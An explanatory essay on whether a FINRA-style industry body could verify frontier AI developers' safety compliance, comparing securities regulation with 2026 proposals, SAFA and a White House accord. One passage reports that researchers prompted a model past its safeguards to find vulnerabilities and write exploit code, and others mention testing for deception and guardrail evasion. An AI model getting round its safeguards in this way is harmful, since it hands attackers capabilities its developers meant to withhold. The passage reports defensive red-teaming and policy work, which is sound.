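# Could a self-regulatory organization for frontier AI developers credibly verify compliance?

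## What a self-regulatory organization is and what it would have to verify

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, run and funded wholly or partly by an industry, that writes and enforces rules for its members. The United States has governed its securities markets through SROs since the 1930s, and Congress has also used them for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing. In 2026, Google, the head of its AI lab Google DeepMind, and the US Treasury Secretary each proposed or helped to draft a version for the companies building the most powerful AI. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026) traces the idea from Mark Thomas's own proposal in April, when he was a student at Harvard Law School, to a White House review in July.

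AI companies already publish promises about which dangers they will test for and what they will do if a test goes badly. Outsiders mostly have to take the companies' word that they keep these promises. A self-regulatory organization, funded by the companies it oversees, would have to check whether they do and impose consequences when they don't.

All these proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the SRO to which almost every American broker-dealer must belong. A broker-dealer, or broker for short, is a firm that trades securities for customers or on its own account. FINRA is a supervised SRO, meaning that its powers rest on a statute and that a government agency, here the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), can review, change or overturn its rules and penalties. FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) describes FINRA as working under the SEC but "not part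 of the government", which is accurate, even though FINRA can end a person's career.

### How the securities model works

Membership is compulsory for most brokers. The U.S. Code's section on *Registration and regulation of brokers and dealers* makes it unlawful for a registered broker to trade almost any security unless it belongs to a registered securities association, with a narrow exception for brokers that trade only on an exchange of which they are members. All other brokers have only one association to join. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, points out that they therefore cannot choose among rule books, as companies can when they choose a stock exchange.

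FINRA drafts its own rules, and the SEC decides whether they take effect. Under the U.S. Code's section on *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations*, the SEC publishes each proposal, takes comments, and normally has 45 days to approve it or open proceedings, which can last until 240 days after publication. If the SEC misses the deadline, the rule counts as approved. Fee changes and interpretations of existing rules take effect on filing, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules without a proposal from FINRA.

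FINRA examines its members to check whether they comply with its rules, and it can compel answers. Its Rule 8210 lets staff inspect and copy a member's books, records and accounts, and demand testimony from the people who work there. FINRA warns recipients that they can be fined, suspended, barred or expelled for failing to respond, or for giving an incomplete or inaccurate answer that isn't promptly corrected. An employee who receives a request cannot satisfy it by giving the documents to the firm. FINRA does not force anyone to hand over legally privileged material, and a member can ask for more time or a narrower request, but the member cannot simply refuse.

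Contested cases go to a hearing panel. The chief hearing officer appoints two industry panellists, usually current or former members of FINRA's committees, to sit with a FINRA hearing officer, according to FINRA's *Adjudications & Decisions*. The National Adjudicatory Council, a committee of industry and non-industry members, reviews the panel's decisions. The member can then appeal to the SEC, which may uphold the penalty, reduce it or set it aside, and then to a federal court. An appeal to the SEC does not automatically put the penalty on hold. In a suit by the brokerage Alpine Securities, however, a federal appeals court held that FINRA's fast-track expulsions likely exceed its authority unless the SEC has reviewed them first, as Mondaq's *FINRA Likely to Amend Expulsion Practices in Wake of DC Circuit Ruling* reports.

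The SEC oversees FINRA as well as the brokers. The statute requires an SRO to enforce its rules unless it has a reasonable justification for not doing so. If FINRA neglects that duty, the SEC can restrict its activities, suspend or revoke its registration, or remove its officers. The SEC can also suspend or expel a broker directly. These powers are a government backstop, meaning that a public authority can act itself if the SRO fails to write, apply or enforce its rules.

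All this takes a large organization. FINRA (2026) counted 3,184 member firms and 639,723 registered representatives in 2025. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) lists about 3,700 employees at the end of that year, down from about 4,200 a year earlier after a round of voluntary buyouts. That is still slightly more than one employee per firm. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating expenses of $1,224 million and operating revenues of $1,623 million. Roughly two-thirds of the revenue comes from fees that rise with a firm's income, trading volume and number of representatives. The budget excludes fines, so FINRA can pay its staff without imposing any.

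Of the 22 seats on FINRA's board, ten are for the industry, eleven are for public governors with no material business relationship with a broker or an SRO, and one is for FINRA's chief executive. FINRA's by-law *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires public governors to outnumber industry governors.

In 2025 FINRA conducted 970 risk-based examinations of member firms, or about three for every ten members, and worked on more than 6,500 other examinations and investigations into specific concerns. It imposed $77.6 million in fines, suspended 235 people, barred 187 and expelled one firm. That number of expulsions was at the low end of the recent range. FINRA's *Key Statistics* lists between one and seven a year from 2020 to 2024.

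So FINRA seldom uses expulsion, its heaviest penalty. Expulsion is severe because that one paragraph of federal law makes FINRA membership a condition of doing securities business with the investing public, and an expelled broker has no second association to join. A firm expelled from a voluntary association can keep doing business. InvestmentNews' *FINRA boots small New York B-D from industry over churning* (2026) reported that in June 2026 FINRA expelled Reid & Rudiger, a New York firm, for churning, which means trading excessively in customers' accounts and running up their costs. FINRA also barred the two founders from working with any other broker. But Reid & Rudiger had only nine brokers and was already nearly out of business. Its case is good evidence of what expulsion does to a firm, but poor evidence that a regulator would expel a very large one, as nearly every member would be in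 frontier AI.

### What frontier developers promise

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whoever drafts the rules has to choose where the frontier begins. Thomas would start by including any organization that maintains a model trained with 10²⁶ or more floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold. He concedes that it measures the scale of training rather than what a model can do, and he wants the supervisor to eventually replace it with a test of capability. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has suggested firm-level financial thresholds. Thomas guesses that the organization would have perhaps a dozen members, far fewer than FINRA.

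A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model shows them. Frameworks commonly cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems acting on their own in harmful ways. The developer usually commits to adding protections, testing further or holding the model back if the model reaches a certain level in testing.

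Compliance is difficult to check when the developer writes the framework and can rewrite it. Anthropic had given a safety guarantee for new model releases that Thomas calls industry-leading. By April 2026 it had abandoned the guarantee, explaining that it saw little sense in binding itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". An examiner arriving a month later could have found Anthropic in full compliance with its remaining commitments. By contrast, a broker cannot remove a FINRA rule it finds ruinous, and FINRA itself needs the SEC's consent to do so.

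Verification means that someone other than the developer checks whether a commitment was kept, using evidence the developer does not control. People use the word for at least three different jobs, and much of the disagreement about an AI version of FINRA comes from confusing them. A hypothetical from Thomas helps distinguish them. If a model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, the rules require the developer to submit the results of a specified battery of further safety tests before releasing it.

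The easiest thing to verify is that the developer has published a framework and that it contains the threshold and the further tests. Anyone can check this online in an afternoon, but it would reveal little beyond whether a company that promised to write a policy had done so.

Checking that the developer followed the promised procedure is much more work. A verifier has to establish that the developer ran the whole battery of tests before the release, and ran it on the version it released rather than an earlier one. If the results were bad, the verifier also has to find out who saw them and what they decided. The evidence is all inside the company, in test logs, dated records and the memories of staff. But these are ordinary factual questions, the sort auditors and examiners ask in other industries.

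Most people want to know whether the model is safe enough, but a developer could keep every promise in its framework and still release a dangerous model. The required tests may miss a danger that nobody thought to test for, the threshold may be in the wrong place, or a safeguard that held for a week of testing may fail against a user who tries for a month. An examiner should also report a skipped test as a breach even if the model turns out to be harmless.

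FINRA's experience bears mainly on procedure. Its examiners check whether a firm kept its records, supervised its staff and dealt fairly with customers. The closest equivalent in finance to a "safe enough" standard is probably the minimum capital a broker must hold, which an examiner can recalculate. Nobody has agreed on a comparable figure for AI models, yet the 2026 proposals would also have the new body judge whether models are safe enough. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes a plan by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, in which the body would run its own safety and security tests on frontier models. This is closer to testing a drug than to inspecting a broker, so success at inspecting brokers is only weak evidence that an SRO could do it.

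### Four conditions of credible verification

Whichever job the body takes on, outsiders have reason to believe its findings only if it has access to the evidence, is competent to judge it, and is independent of the firm it is examining. The firm can also ignore a bad finding unless it has consequences for the firm. These four conditions are a convenient way to sort the arguments about an AI regulator, but they don't come from a statute or any of the proposals. They also overlap. For example, FINRA gets access to records largely because refusing it has consequences.

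FINRA has strong access to information, and Rule 8210 is only part of the reason. It also monitors the markets directly, processing an average of 884.9 billion market events a day in 2025, and it reviewed about 15,000 investor complaints that year. Each trade involves two parties and is usually recorded by an exchange or reporting system, so if a broker falsifies its own books, other records usually remain. A safety test that a developer runs on its own computers may leave no record anywhere else. An examiner of AI developers with the powers Rule 8210 gives FINRA would therefore still depend heavily on what the company had chosen to record.

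FINRA hires much of its expertise, and pay and benefits make up about two-thirds of its expenses. It also draws on members' knowledge through advisory committees and the industry panellists who hear cases. Even so, Bernard Madoff ran an enormous fraud from inside the industry, and Thomas lists the affair among the failures from which a new SRO should learn. He thinks Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers in a way that a dozen AI companies could not. That seems right, but an AI examiner is more likely to have trouble understanding what a company produces than noticing the company.

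On paper, FINRA looks weakest on independence. The firms it examines pay most of its costs and hold ten of the seats on its board, and the current chair is an industry governor. But the board also has public governors, FINRA keeps fines separate from its budget, and the SEC examines FINRA's work.

FINRA's penalties range from small fines to expulsion, and the most severe ones have force because Congress made membership compulsory for brokers. Without that requirement, FINRA would still have its staff, rule book and hearing panels, but any broker facing a serious penalty could resign. Frontier developers could do the same today, because no law requires them to join a self-regulatory organization. They also differ from brokers in most of the other ways that matter to an examiner.

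| | Brokers | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 3,184 in 2025, of which 2,832 were small | Perhaps a dozen, on Thomas's estimate, nearly all large |
| Measurability of conduct | Trades, charges and capital are numbers, and other parties often hold a record of them | Test results depend on how the developer ran the test; no agreed measure of "safe enough" |
| Secrecy | Members must produce records and testimony on demand | Training data, methods and test results are proprietary or exist only as insiders' know-how |
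| Statute | Federal law forbids almost all trading without membership | No federal law makes membership of a safety body compulsory |
| Supervisor | The SEC, which can rewrite rules, overturn penalties and act on its own | None yet; proposals name the SEC or an agency built from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre |

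## The case for an industry body under government supervision

Supporters of a supervised SRO for frontier AI argue that most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, that government pay won't draw many of them away, and that only a government can bind a company to a rule it dislikes. They don't claim that the companies deserve trust. Joseph Hoefer, of the firm Monument Advocacy, gives the conservative version of the argument in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) as "delegate expertise, not sovereignty."

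### The safety race and the limits of ordinary regulation

Thomas made the fullest argument in April, beginning with competition. A developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later and loses customers. It may then lose the investors it needs to pay for the computing power for its next model. Each developer therefore has a reason to cut corners, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. His examples are Anthropic abandoning a safety guarantee and OpenAI shortening its safety testing before release. Demis Hassabis, who runs one of the competitors, agrees. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* describes the companies as locked in a commercial and geopolitical race in which the technology is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it.

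Thomas would make membership compulsory. If every developer has to run the same tests, none of them falls behind by running them. Every major developer except Elon Musk's xAI belonged in April to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for cooperating on risk, but the Forum cannot make anyone join or comply. Hassabis would also let the new body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

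The incentive is real, but there is little evidence that it drove these particular decisions. Anthropic's explanation for its retreat, that competitors were racing ahead, is the company's own account. Common rules also protect cautious companies only against competitors bound by the same rules. In the week that Hassabis published his essay, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones. Thomas would forbid American cloud companies from offering foreign models that the SRO had not certified, but he accepts that a determined user could still reach them.

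A regulator also needs to know what the developers know, and Thomas stresses that much of this knowledge is secret or unwritten. An SRO could hire people able to interpret it. In July, Thomas estimated that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, which an industry-funded body could afford to pay. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, also stressed market-rate salaries in an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Walker, 2026). Developers would also lend research and safety staff to the committees that draft the rules.

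High salaries would make the examiners more competent but wouldn't necessarily give them access to the evidence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy call a FINRA-style body a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem. They also point out that in July 2026 outside evaluators saw models only at a company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. An AI examiner would need something like FINRA's power to demand records and testimony, but none of Thomas, Google or Hassabis has drafted such a power.

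The law also changes more slowly than the models. Thomas notes that a framework written for OpenAI's GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. He would follow FINRA in having a faster and a slower process for changing rules. New benchmarks and changes to test procedures could take effect at once, and the agency would have a period in which to suspend them. Larger changes would go through public comment and agency review within months. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about once a quarter at first. Much would depend on which changes qualify for the faster process. Walker observes that models advance every few months, so a rule that needs full review could arrive a model generation late.

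An SRO left to itself might not use its speed. By July, Thomas thought the SRO's best strategy would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. He therefore wants the supervisor to be able to demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and to write the rule itself if the SRO's response is inadequate. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can already order a standard for electricity grid reliability, but Thomas says it cannot impose consequences if the standard is poor. He would therefore also give the supervisor the SEC's power to rewrite an SRO's rules.

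The remaining argument is about irreversible harm. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a lawsuit comes too late, and the developer probably couldn't pay the damages. Thomas expects developers to discount their liability for that reason. He doubts that insurance would fill the gap, because the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft. He therefore wants testing before release, and in July he extended that proposal to models that developers use only internally.

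The race and the risk of irreversible harm are good arguments for binding rules and early testing, but a government agency could provide both. The case for an industry body in particular rests on pay and speed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants Washington to guard against catastrophic risks from frontier models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he would give the job to a federal agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, that would have the power from its first day to block a model's release.

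### The federal interventions of June 2026

The idea became more urgent in June, when the federal government twice held back frontier models without settled rules for doing so. On 2 June President Trump had issued an executive order creating a process for developers to share their most advanced models with the government before release. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the White House had pulled an earlier draft in May, reportedly because the president feared it would make it harder for American companies to compete with China. The signed order asked for up to 30 days of access, while the earlier draft would reportedly have asked for up to 90.

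On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

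After the government learned of Amazon's report, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models, in a letter Anthropic received on 12 June (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests. The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30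 June. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had an obvious interest in showing that the flaw was minor. Anthropic also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing frontier models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

OpenAI gave way before it received an order, confirming on 26 June that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection to letting this kind of process "become the long-term default". The public release followed in July, after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. Hassabis called the crackdown on Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global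 AI watchdog* (2026).

Nobody had agreed on how serious a way around a model's safeguards must be before its developer has to withdraw the model. Anthropic has since started drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each technique on how much capability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. An SRO could write standards like this one, and a supervisor could make them binding.

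The June episode is therefore good evidence that the government needs published rules, but weaker evidence that an industry body should write them. A public agency with a clear standard and an appeal process would also have addressed Anthropic's complaint, and Anthropic asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". An SRO could also be slower in an emergency. The Commerce Department acted three days after the release, and a hearing panel would probably have taken much longer.

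The uncertainty continued after the executive order. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework for frontier developers in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### How the designs differ

Google published its version, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), on 25 June, less than two weeks after the Commerce Department's letter. Google calls the proposed body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Hassabis published his essay on 14 July, and Thomas revised his own plan on 30 July.

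Between those two dates, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. The article, republished by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter and left many details open. Unusually, the plan would give Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks a larger role in setting the standards, alongside the AI companies.

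| | Thomas, April | Google, June | Hassabis, July | Thomas, July | Bessent plan, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership threshold | Set by law; could combine computing power, revenue and research spending | 10²⁶ operations at first, then a test of capability | Scores on benchmarks that the body sets and updates | 10²⁶ operations at first; the supervisor later substitutes a test of capability | Not reported |
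| Funding | Fees from developers | Industry | Mostly industry | Levy on companies that provide computing power | Unclear |
| Board | One seat per member firm, plus independent directors | Independent and industry directors, in no stated ratio | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source members | Elected industry governors, outnumbered by independent ones | Not reported |
| Who tests or audits | Developers submit test results; the SRO or outside auditors check | Developers attest; outside auditors review them yearly | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The SRO's enforcement staff | Unclear |
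| Voluntary or compulsory | Compulsory | Voluntary audits at first; compulsory ones possible later | Voluntary at first, then required for release in the US | Compulsory; a voluntary body could come first | Unclear |
| Sanctions | The SRO can suspend a model, fine its developer or bar it from operating | None specified | No US release for a model that fails, once the tests are compulsory | Lighter ones from the SRO; suspensions and large fines from the supervisor | Not reported |
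| Supervisor | A new agency drawing on CAISI's expertise | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal, but unnamed | An agency built from CAISI, within Commerce | SEC |

The most important difference for verification is who produces the evidence. Under Google's plan, a developer would attest before each major release that it had followed its own published safety framework. Once a year, an outside firm would audit whether it had. The auditors would see a predefined set of documents, such as model cards, the developer's summaries of a model's abilities and test results. The developer could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditors finalized their report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Google proposes these limits to keep audits consistent and protect trade secrets. But auditors who see only the developer's documents might never learn that it had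 run a required test on an earlier version of the model than the one it released. Google expects auditors to examine the models themselves later, once agreed standards exist.

Hassabis would have the body test models from the start for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, signs of deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. Developers would help design the first tests. The body would eventually write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Secret tests would produce much better evidence about the model, but they would not reveal whether the developer had kept its other promises. Hassabis would only encourage companies to protect their systems, vet key staff and pay for enough safety research. Under Thomas's July plan, enforcement staff would both test models and audit how developers select data, train models and monitor them after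 release.

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. Passing the tests would become compulsory once the tests had proved "effective and robust", but he doesn't say who would decide that or by when. Kahn reported that Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher and scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, wants a precise roadmap from voluntary to compulsory testing, and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. Google's proposal leaves a similar gap, since Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, describes the audits as voluntary.

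Hoefer defends a voluntary start by citing the precedent of securities brokers. Congress did not generally require them to join an SRO until 1983, about half a century after it began using SROs to govern the securities markets. That precedent supports starting with voluntary membership, but it also suggests that compulsion could take much longer to follow than Hassabis expects.

The voluntary start may also help explain why the idea became popular so fast. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed Hassabis's proposal, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control. If the first stage were mandatory, their support would be stronger evidence of willingness to be examined.

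There is also a dispute about who should decide which companies count as frontier developers. Hassabis would let the body decide, while Google would allow either the body or the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology to write the capability test. Thomas and Hoefer want to keep the decision away from the members. As Thomas points out, the threshold determines who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules, so existing members would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves.

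### How Thomas changed his design

Between April and July, Thomas reduced the members' control over the body. He originally gave every member firm a seat on the board. In the later version, members elect the industry governors, and independent governors outnumber the industry governors by two or three. Thomas feared that a seat for every firm would make the board too large to work well. If a dozen members each held a seat, an independent majority of two would mean a board of 26, compared with FINRA's 22. He also thought elected governors would find it harder to push through rules that favoured a single company. The founding developers might still insist on their own seats at first, so he would have the statute end that arrangement once membership passed a set number.

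A committee with an independent majority would nominate the independent governors. Each candidate would need the support of most industry governors and most sitting independent ones, so the companies could veto people meant to outvote them. The supervisor could reject an approved candidate, but only the board could remove a sitting governor, and terms would last longer than four years. After the court case *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, so Thomas no longer expects any supervisor to be insulated from politics. He wants these protections so that the board can be independent instead.

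The proposed funding also changed. In the April version, developers would pay fees to the SRO. In July, Thomas proposed a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. This would reduce any single developer's financial influence over the SRO. It would also raise money from the use of foreign and open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) on American infrastructure. The statute would set a minimum and a maximum for the levy as a share of spending on computing. The SRO's funding would still not be fully separate from developers, because Google both builds frontier models and sells computing power.

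Thomas also moved the heaviest penalties from the SRO to its government supervisor. His April proposal let the SRO suspend a model, fine its developer or, in extreme cases, stop the company from operating. By July he expected the SRO to handle lighter measures, such as extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender, and the supervisor to handle suspensions and large fines. He thought limited budgets would naturally lead to this division, and that giving the SRO exclusive power to enforce would invite a constitutional challenge.

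### From a test score to an appeal

Thomas gives the example of a model that crosses a biological-risk threshold and so needs further tests before release. Under both versions, the developer must add protections or hold the model back if the results are inadequate. The two versions would differ in what happens if the developer releases the model without finishing the tests.

At the time of the April version, Thomas wanted to turn the Frontier Model Forum into the SRO. In that version, the Forum can suspend the model and impose fines that carry the force of federal law. If the Forum does nothing, the supervising agency can sue to suspend the model, provided Congress has given the agency the power to enforce the rules directly.

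In the July version, the SRO's enforcement staff discover the missing tests, and the developer can dispute their finding. The two sides first try to reach a settlement that fixes the problem. If they fail, the case goes to a formal hearing, and the developer can appeal the decision to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. The supervisor can also bring its own case, and Thomas expects it to do so for violations serious enough for a suspension.

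He doesn't say whether the model would stay available during the hearing and appeals. A delay in collecting a fine from a broker usually does little harm, but if a model can help someone make a pathogen, leaving it available for a few weeks could defeat the purpose of the rule. Suspension would also come too late for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

Another weakness of the April example is that Thomas did not specify who would run the original benchmark. If the developer ran it, a careless or deliberately weak test could keep the score below the threshold that requires additional testing. His later decision to have the SRO's staff do the testing makes this much less likely.

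### What Thomas concedes

In July, Thomas called enforcement the "least developed component" of the proposals. He found rough agreement that models should meet a standard before release, but no description of who would check compliance or what would happen when a developer contested or broke a ruling. In his own design, companies would push the SRO to examine their rivals, because each rule burdens some companies more than others. The statute would also require the SRO to enforce its rules, and the supervisor could punish it for neglecting this duty or act before it did.

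These safeguards need a supervisor that is able and willing to use its powers. Thomas would build that supervisor on CAISI. Kahn reported that CAISI lost its director in July, after he had spent only about three months in the job.

Thomas also accepts that only legislation could create the full system. He suggests that in the meantime the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and protect it from antitrust liability. The government could then buy AI only from companies that followed standards approved by CAISI. This might attract developers that want federal contracts, but it would give the government little leverage over those willing to forgo them. The administration circulated a draft executive order calling for an AI SRO, but work on it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator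 Stalls*. By September, the leading developers were reportedly planning a body without government oversight.

Thomas's largest concession is that Congress could "in theory" give a government regulator the same advantages as an SRO. It could let the agency pay market salaries, fund it through a charge on the industry, free it from the usual rulemaking timetable and put industry experts on its technical committees. But he argues that Congress has never given a direct regulator this combination, while it has repeatedly given it to SROs. His preference for an SRO therefore rests largely on a prediction about what Congress would pass. The history he cites makes that prediction plausible, but Congress has not passed a law creating an SRO for AI either.

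## The case for an industry body without government

Supporters of a purely private body start with Congress's lack of agreement on AI legislation. At the end of September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that consensus was "elusive" and that technical advances had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in a report the House's AI task force had finished less than two years before. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress is at an impasse and President Trump still opposes federal legislation.

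Johnson's explanation of why Congress had not acted also supports starting without Congress. A law that takes two years to negotiate could be out of date when it passes. Developers that already agree on much of what to test for could settle a common standard in weeks and revise it with each generation of models. They also employ most of the people able to write such a standard. Thomas uses that point to argue for a supervised body, but it applies equally well to an unsupervised one.

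Trump made a cruder version of the argument from expertise when he told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because the models are so complex. But that complexity should make the models hard for private auditors to inspect too, not just for government inspectors, and six companies had promised Trump that same day that they would bring in outside auditors.

One argument for an industry body is that private standards can later become law, as safety frameworks partly have. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within about eight months. In 2025, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it. By then, legislators had several working examples to consult.

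Electricity is an older precedent. American utilities set up a voluntary reliability council in 1968, three years after a blackout across the Northeast. In 2005 Congress provided for compulsory reliability standards, which the council's successor now writes. Congress had an existing organization and rule book to build on, but it acted 37 years after the council began, and only after a blackout in 2003 had cut off power to about 50 million people. Investigators found that utilities had broken several of the council's voluntary standards in the hours before that blackout.

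So a private arrangement can lead to a statute, but it can also stay private for decades. The signatories of the September agreement don't seem to agree on which they want. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start". Dario Amodei went further in November, setting out principles for legislation alongside the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Trump said that AI companies should police themselves.

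### How the plan for a private body arose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed a standards body before any of them said so in public. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates the talks to before 12 September, when Amodei called on developers to coordinate on testing and auditing.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued mainly that developers must slow the improvement of their models' capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Anthropic had always hoped to make companies compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top", but he now thought the risks required more. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all supported a slowdown.

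OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and traced the idea to Hassabis's July proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two days earlier, Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez competes with those labs, but his complaint about who writes the rules doesn't depend on his motives. An agreement among rivals also carries antitrust risk.

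On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes the change to a draft executive order that failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, Li Jia), a Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that the order stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

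If that account is right, SAFA was created partly on White House instructions and its founders were not trying to escape supervision, which should count somewhat in their favour. The account is less reassuring about what comes next, because the administration has asked for an agreement without promising to enforce it. All of these details come from unnamed sources in one publication.

### What SAFA would do

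Under the plan, SAFA's main jobs would be to support third-party testing of models before release, write standards for reporting safety and security incidents, certify independent auditors, and spell out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made.

Li mentions this last job only briefly, but it may matter most for verification. An auditor cannot check whether a company has tested a model "thoroughly" until somebody defines thorough testing. If a developer has promised to assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, SAFA could specify which tests count, how close to release the developer must run them, and what records it must keep. An auditor could then establish whether the developer had skipped a test. SAFA would not need legal powers to write this definition, and three leading developers could adopt it at once.

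Much of the rest is undecided. In September, the working group was still discussing whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already does some of this work, but part of the group thought it lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models. Some wanted SAFA to run tests in addition to CAISI's. Nobody had settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work.

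SAFA would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment. The planners didn't expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round, although the standards could apply to a model that later crossed the capability threshold. Critics told The Information that this could exclude some competitors, especially open-weight developers, from writing the standards.

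The companies seem to want people with standing outside the industry to lead SAFA. The list of candidates for chief executive, chair and similar posts included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. The possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the head of the nonprofit evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. The companies had not yet approached everyone on the list. Christiano is well qualified, but his roles tie him to one of SAFA's founding members and to the agency whose work SAFA might duplicate.

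Stan notes that nobody has said what enforcement powers SAFA would have. SAFA is modeled on FINRA, but the features they would share are ones FINRA could have had as a trade association. By early December, SAFA had not launched, and the companies had published no charter or membership rules. The firmest dates for outside auditing came instead from an agreement the White House arranged five days after the SAFA story appeared.

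### The accord of 29 September

The White House called the agreement the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but the document Trump posted is titled White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses his preferred term for AI. One of its two pages holds the signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Huang for Nvidia, Musk for xAI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for OpenAI.

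Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and after deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
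2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
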